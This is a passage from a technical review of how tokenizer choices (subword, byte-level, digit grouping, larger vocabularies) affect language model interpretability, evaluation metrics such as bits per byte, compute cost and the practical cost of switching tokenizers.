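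This is the closest audio parallel to the way a text model rebuilds "northeastern" from four pieces. A left-to-right text model can rebuild a word only at its last piece, but HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 attend in both directions, so any frame can receive information about the whole word. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (2023) found this information concentrated near the centre of a word, so the central frame is a sensible one to read.

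CosyVoice3 has a feature that responds to the word "middle" in both text and speech, so the model apparently represents a word across many speech tokens. The evidence for how audio models do this is weaker than the evidence for text models, because Huo and Dunbar only trained probes on audio models, whereas Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find the parts of a text model that assemble a word.

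## Choosing a tokenization for interpretability and what it costs

Meister observes in *TokEval* (2026) that developers usually choose a tokenizer by rules of thumb, such as vocabulary size and how much it shortens text, and rarely revisit the choice. Because they choose so loosely, they could also consider interpretability without setting aside much else.

### The case for a more readable tokenization

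A designer who chooses a tokenizer partly for interpretability assumes that tokenization changes a model's internals in predictable ways and that some of these changes help people understand the model. The benefit also has to persist when the model is retrained, and the drawbacks have to be acceptable.

The best evidence that the changes are predictable comes from arithmetic. Baeumel and colleagues predicted that a model that writes sums digit by digit would represent later digits at the equals sign only when the first digit depends on them, and their results matched. But the tokenizer is only one of many influences. Fu and colleagues could read the last digit of a number from some networks but not from others with the same tokenizer, and language models rebuild most split words in their early layers. It is therefore hard to predict how cleanly a model will represent something. But a designer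 can often predict where a piece of information will be, because the tokenizer always determines what input a position has received and what the model has to predict there.

Whether this helps anyone is less clear, because finer tokens may only spread the same information over more positions. A byte-level model with half as many active features per position as a subword model can still have twice as many over a whole passage. But researchers seldom need to read a whole passage. Someone checking a sum would like each digit to be its own token, while someone looking for mentions of a person would like the whole name to be one token. These preferences conflict, so a tokenization can be easier to interpret only for a particular purpose.

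Developers also replace their models regularly, so a benefit that vanished with each new training run would be of little use. This is of some concern because even autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds share less than half of their features. However, ordinary training doesn't change the tokenizer. A benefit that follows directly from the tokenizer, such as having to output only one digit at a time, should return in every run, while one that depends on what the optimizer happens to find may not. *TokSuite* provides indirect evidence that tokenizer effects persist. It reports that models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer lost 26, 26 and 22 percent of their accuracy on altered text at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. This measures behaviour, though, and features might be less stable.

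The possible loss of capability is probably the weakest point in the case for choosing a tokenizer for interpretability. A company that competes on capability has little reason to accept even a small loss for a benefit its customers never see. The best reply is that many tokenizers perform about equally well, so a designer could choose the one that most helps interpretability and lose almost nothing. To judge this, the designer needs a fair way to compare models with different tokenizers.

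### Why bits per byte favours some tokenizers

A language model's loss on a text is the number of bits it needs to encode that text. The average loss per token is no use for comparing tokenizers, because a longer token contains more to predict. Researchers therefore usually divide by bytes. If a tokenizer splits a text of $B$ bytes into $N$ tokens and the model's total loss is $L$ bits, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{B} = \frac{N}{B} \times \frac{L}{N}.$$

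The first factor is the number of tokens per byte and the second is the loss per token. Many papers describe the product as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that it isn't, using models that have learned nothing. An untrained model gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so every token costs $\log_2 V$ bits and the formula becomes

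$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B} \times \log_2 V.$$

A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, but the two changes don't cancel. For BPE tokenizers on English web text, the results are:

| Vocabulary size | Tokens per byte | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 0.222 | 14.56 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.197 | 20.00 | 3.93 |

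The middle model scores best even though none of these models has learned anything. BPE builds its vocabulary from real text, so common strings have their own tokens and get a fairly high probability before training starts. By contrast, a tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of $k$ bytes, with an entry for every possible block, produces $1/k$ tokens per byte at $8k$ bits each, which is always 8 bits per byte. The best vocabulary size for an untrained BPE model also varies with the language, from 504 entries for Hindi to about 117,000 for Russian.

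Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no other metric solves the problem completely. They consider three desirable properties:

- For a given tokenizer, only the true distribution of text gets the best expected score.
- Two models with identical predictions get identical scores, even if their tokenizers divide the text differently.
- Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

Suppose two untrained models, A and B, have different tokenizers and make different predictions, and real text follows A's predictions exactly. Let C be a model with A's tokenizer and B's predictions. C scores worse than A by the first property and the same as B by the second. A and B therefore can't have the same score, so the third property fails.

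Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third. Subtracting the untrained model's score for each tokenizer would make untrained models tie, but two models with identical predictions could then get different scores. The adjusted score would measure how much a model's score had changed during training. Bits per byte is arguably more useful to a designer, because the tokenizer is part of the finished system and the head start it gives is a real advantage.

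### Why a lower loss may not mean better answers

Even a fair measure of loss might not predict how well a model performs on a task. Schaeffer and Koyejo used Meister's released models, which combine the same 24-layer network with 85 different tokenizers and were trained on the same documents. They compared each model's bits per byte on a test's own text with its score on that test. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower loss always goes with a higher score. The correlation was −0.30 for maths word problems, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and 0.02 for English grammar.

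Multiple-choice questions suggest one reason why loss and accuracy can differ. The loss on the correct answer depends on how well the model predicts that the reply will be one of the listed options, and on how well it chooses among them. Accuracy depends only on the choice. In 49 models from *TokSuite* and *TokEval*, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers came from predicting that the reply would be a listed option. Task scores are noisy, however, and across Meister's tokenizers they varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would between repeated runs.

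A designer who wants to know how much a tokenizer lowers a model's performance will probably have to train models with it, rather than predict the effect from the tokenizer alone. Meister found that one statistic, which measures how evenly a text uses the vocabulary, had a rank correlation of −0.80 with bits per byte in the languages the models were trained on, but a correlation of only 0.21 with scores on a programming test. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) looked for a predictive statistic in three sets of models and found none that worked across models, languages and tasks.

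Another difficulty is deciding what to hold equal, since finer tokens mean more positions for the same text. The largest study of this trade-off is by Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, who trained 988 byte-grouping models and 320 subword or character-level ones. Together with the work of Wang and colleagues in *Byte Language Models*, the main comparisons differ as follows:

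| Comparison | Held equal | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| *TokSuite* | 100 billion training tokens | Text read, from about 100 GB for bytes to 471 GB with Gemma 2's tokenizer |
| Meister (85 tokenizers) | Training documents | 9.0 to 10.5 billion tokens; 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | Training compute | Amount of text and model size, chosen separately for each tokenizer |
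| Wang and colleagues (main models) | Layers and number of training updates | Byte-level models process four times as many positions per update |

The *TokSuite* models do roughly the same computation in their layers for the same number of tokens, but the byte-level model covers only about a fifth as much text as the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer, so it would need 4.7 times as many positions to process the same text. Among Meister's models, the finest tokenization produces only about 17 percent more tokens than the coarsest, so these models provide little evidence about how much computation very fine tokens add.

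### Larger tokens and whole words

A vocabulary with more whole words should reduce how much early layers must rebuild words from pieces. It would also make circuits easier to analyze, because more names would have a single position and a single logit. The evidence on detokenization supports these gains well, but nobody has shown that whole-word tokens make a model's features sparser overall. Whole-word tokens also hide spelling from the model. Splitting words at linguistically sensible places does not guarantee that a model will rebuild them, as Busigin and Pinter found with "advanced".

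Limisiewicz and colleagues measured the cost in English. They trained models at several compute budgets, counted in arithmetic operations, and found the best model size for each tokenizer. To get shorter tokens without changing the tokenizer's design, they disabled most of the vocabulary of a standard BPE tokenizer. For longer ones, they used SuperBPE, which allows tokens to span several words. The lowest losses, in bits per byte, were:

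| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | $10^{20}$ operations | $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1.01 | 1.052 | 0.903 |
| BPE with 90% of its vocabulary disabled | 3.71 | 0.955 | 0.847 |
| Ordinary BPE | 4.57 | 0.946 | 0.848 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 0.953 | 0.858 |

Between 3.7 and 4.6 bytes per token, the loss barely changes at the larger compute budget, so a designer has some freedom in choosing token length. If we interpolate between the budgets Limisiewicz and colleagues tested, SuperBPE needs about 1.5 times as much training compute as ordinary BPE to reach the same loss of 0.858. But it produces about a quarter fewer tokens for the same text, so a model of the same size needs less compute to run. They also cite earlier work in which longer tokens improved task scores even though bits per byte got worse.

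Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated that, at a vocabulary of 200,000, an untrained model with SuperBPE is 0.88 bits per byte ahead of one with BPE. In the table, the trained models with SuperBPE are slightly behind, so training evidently removes most of that advantage.

Limisiewicz and colleagues estimate that the best token length falls slowly as compute grows. For their byte-grouping models, it was 3.69 bytes at the smaller compute budget and 3.33 at the larger one. Very large training runs may therefore favour somewhat finer tokens, which would leave the early layers with more rebuilding to do. Minixhofer and colleagues found that enlarging the vocabulary of a one-billion-parameter subword model stopped being worthwhile somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 entries, because scoring every possible next token dominated the computation.

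The case for longer tokens is stronger outside English. Limisiewicz and colleagues put the best token length at about 8.1 bytes for Hindi and 5.7 for Russian, partly because UTF-8 uses more bytes per character for those languages. Popular tokenizers split Hindi and Vietnamese much more finely than is efficient. Longer tokens in these languages should save compute and reduce the amount of detokenization the model has to do, so this is one of the few changes that could improve both efficiency and interpretability.

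A tokenizer can also be more consistent without being coarser. The most robust of *TokSuite*'s 14 models used TokenMonster, which has only 32,000 tokens and was built from English text. That model's accuracy fell by an average of 17 percent when the input contained typing errors, unusual spellings and similar changes, compared with 22 to 27 percent for the others, including 22 percent for the byte-level model.

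*TokSuite* suggests that TokenMonster did well because it gives the same word the same tokens more often. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" and another for "hello" with a space before it, whereas TokenMonster treats them alike. The comparison can't confirm this explanation because the 14 tokenizers differ in many ways at once. Tokenizing words more consistently might also reduce the number of duplicate features, but that is a guess. The TokenMonster model was less accurate on unaltered questions.

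### Digits

Giving each digit its own token makes it easier to see what a model computes at each step, though the controlled evidence for this comes from tiny models that only do addition. It may also improve capability, since Kreitner and colleagues found that single-digit tokens consistently worked better than three-digit ones. The drawback is longer sequences, since a nine-digit number takes nine positions instead of three.

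Meister's models give a rough idea of how single-digit tokens affect general ability. Five of the tokenizers use the UnigramLM algorithm and have no token with more than one digit. Their models scored 82.4 to 84.1 percent on English grammar, among the best results. On text in 215 languages, most absent from training, they used 2.67 to 2.69 bits per byte, slightly worse than the 2.62 to 2.66 for models with BPE. However, UnigramLM also splits ordinary words differently, so the single-digit tokens may have little to do with either result.

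A less drastic option is to keep three-digit tokens but group digits from the right, so that 1234567 becomes 1/234/567. Each token then always covers the same place values, as Fu and colleagues' explanation of clean number features requires. In Meister's comparison, tokenizers whose groups matched place values more closely tended to give a lower loss on code (rank correlation −0.62), but they did not do significantly better on the programming test. The model with right-aligned groups was in the middle of the range on grammar, so this change seems to do very little harm.

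### Bytes and learned groups

There is good evidence that reading single bytes gives a model direct access to spelling. The evidence that a model learning its own byte groups will settle on units people recognise is much weaker, since small H-Nets formed groups that matched word parts no better than chance, and Bolmo learned to copy an existing tokenizer's boundaries.

Wang and colleagues report that plain byte transformers consistently outperform subword ones as models grow, which is true at equal parameter counts but not at equal training compute. In their main comparison, only the byte-level models had hash embeddings and early training on averaged embeddings, which nearly doubles the text read per training position. At a billion parameters, the byte-level model scored 99.6 percent on word manipulation and 39.4 percent on reading text in images, compared with 76.4 and 31.5 percent for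 the subword model. Both models were trained on tasks like those in the word manipulation test.

Some of this advantage comes from the additional computation. When Wang and colleagues ran the subword models' layers four times, these models answered ordinary questions better than the byte-level ones. They also tried to reduce the computation per byte with a model that uses only about a billion of its 5.4 billion parameters for each byte. It had a lower loss than an ordinary subword model with 3.3 billion parameters. But a subword token covers about 4.6 bytes, so the byte-level model still used roughly 40 percent more parameters per byte of text. A fair comparison would also give the subword model the same sparse design.

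The character-level models of Limisiewicz and colleagues, which lack such improvements, needed much more compute than ordinary BPE models to reach the same loss. By interpolation, they needed about eight times as much at the smaller compute budget and about six times as much at the larger one.

Generating text one byte at a time is probably especially slow, but a common technique could remove much of the delay. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, the large byte-level model accepted an average of 9.53 drafted bytes per step, about the same as the subword model's 9.52. The large byte-level model still has to process every byte.

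Grouping bytes reduces the cost further. To convert Olmo 3 7B into Bolmo, Minixhofer and colleagues trained on 9.8 billion tokens in the first stage and 39.3 billion in the second, which used less than 1 percent of a typical pretraining budget. Their average scores, in percent, compare the two models with BLT, a byte-grouping model trained from scratch:

| Skill | Olmo 3 7B (subword) | Bolmo 7B | BLT 7B |
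|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 56.0 | 75.1 | 49.3 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 | 15.7 |
| Science and technology, multiple choice | 66.3 | 65.5 | 49.0 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 77.7 | 75.8 | 56.6 |
| Open-ended questions | 72.4 | 70.9 | 68.4 |

Bolmo scores much higher than Olmo 3 on spelling but somewhat lower on mathematics. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the additional training itself, which also affected a version of Olmo 3 that kept its tokenizer. The spelling gain comes partly from exercises added to the training data, but Bolmo still did better than Olmo 3 after both trained on them. BLT's low scores are weaker evidence about the effect of using bytes, because its training data and training length were different.

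Bolmo has 7.63 billion parameters, compared with 7.30 billion for Olmo 3, and it became faster than Olmo 3 only when its groups averaged about 6.6 bytes. Longer groups gradually reduce quality. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that a smaller model with shorter groups performed better than a larger model with longer groups when both took about the same compute to run. The smaller model, with 3.3 billion parameters and four-byte groups, scored 70.6 percent on a test of completing everyday descriptions, while the larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters and eight-byte groups, scored 68.6 percent.

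A converted model gives interpretability researchers access to spelling with modest drawbacks, but its groups are roughly the old word pieces. A model that learns new groups might have more readable units, but researchers would have to deal with boundaries that shift with context.

### Separate input and output tokens, and new shapes for images

Input and output tokens don't have to be the same. A model could read whole words, which would remove most of the need for detokenization, and write in smaller units, which would limit how much it has to compute at each position. Experiments by Baeumel and colleagues support the idea for addition, but no one has measured the drawbacks for a full language model that reads words and writes letters.

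Bolmo is a partial precedent. At each byte, it adds the embedding of the longest subword that ends there, but it still writes single bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues report that a larger input table can improve performance without slowing the model down, because looking up a row takes almost no computation. One difficulty is that a language model's output becomes its next input. A model that reads whole words but writes single letters would have to decide when "cat" is finished and replace the three letters with one input token, or else read its own text differently from the user's.

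For images, the superpixels of Aasan and colleagues made attributions sharper but reduced speed by about 19 percent. Their effect on sparsity and polysemanticity is unknown.

### Improving the tools instead

Researchers can get some of these benefits without changing the tokenizer. In GPT-2 Small, a lookup table for single tokens reduced the number of active autoencoder entries by about a quarter. Reading a split word at its last piece avoids much of the confusion in earlier positions, and researchers can group the tokens of a name into one span when they search for a circuit. These methods work on existing models and add work only for the people who use them, whereas changing the tokenizer may raise the cost of every later training run and every reply.

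Training with sparse weights keeps the tokenizer but requires a new model. In small models, it made circuits about sixteen times smaller. This effect is much larger than any that controlled experiments have shown for tokenization, although the two have not been compared on the same tasks.

Better tools, such as a better autoencoder, can't recover information that a model hasn't computed. A model that writes a sum digit by digit may not have computed the later digits when it reaches the equals sign. Changing the tokenizer makes the most sense in cases like this, where a researcher needs information to be present at a particular position.

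### The practical price of switching

Subword tokens are still standard. Schaeffer and Koyejo report that most current open models use BPE that starts from bytes, or a related tokenizer that can fall back on bytes. Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3. This survey doesn't cover closed models, but Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied on subwords.

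Larger vocabularies keep more words whole, which is desirable for interpretability, but developers have other reasons to want them, such as shorter sequences and better coverage of many languages. Limisiewicz and colleagues estimate that the best token length falls as compute increases, which favors shorter tokens, at least for English. A company could therefore reverse the trend toward larger vocabularies for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

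A developer who switches tokenizers has to adapt everything from text processing to output formatting. Interpretability researchers also have to replace or recheck more specialised tools. Per-token lookup tables no longer match the vocabulary, prompts chosen because every name was one token have to be checked again, and autoencoders trained on the old model may stop working. Replacing the autoencoders takes a lot of training, because a large model has dozens of layers and an autoencoder for just one can require billions of tokens, as it did for Paulo and Belrose. The new autoencoders also won't learn quite the same features as the old ones, so earlier findings about a feature may not carry over.

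Conversion could preserve some of this work. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions and added the difference between its main layers and the original's to Bolmo. Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, about the same as the Olmo 3 version's 66.9 percent. Bolmo's main layers evidently stayed similar enough to Olmo 3's for changes made to one model to work in the other. This makes it more likely that old autoencoders would work too, but nobody has reported trying them.

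Switching tokenizers also makes it harder to compare a new model's features with those of older models. Developers could reduce the problem by releasing a pair of small models with each switch, one with the old tokenizer and one with the new, trained on the same text. Researchers could then measure the effect of the switch before they study the larger model.
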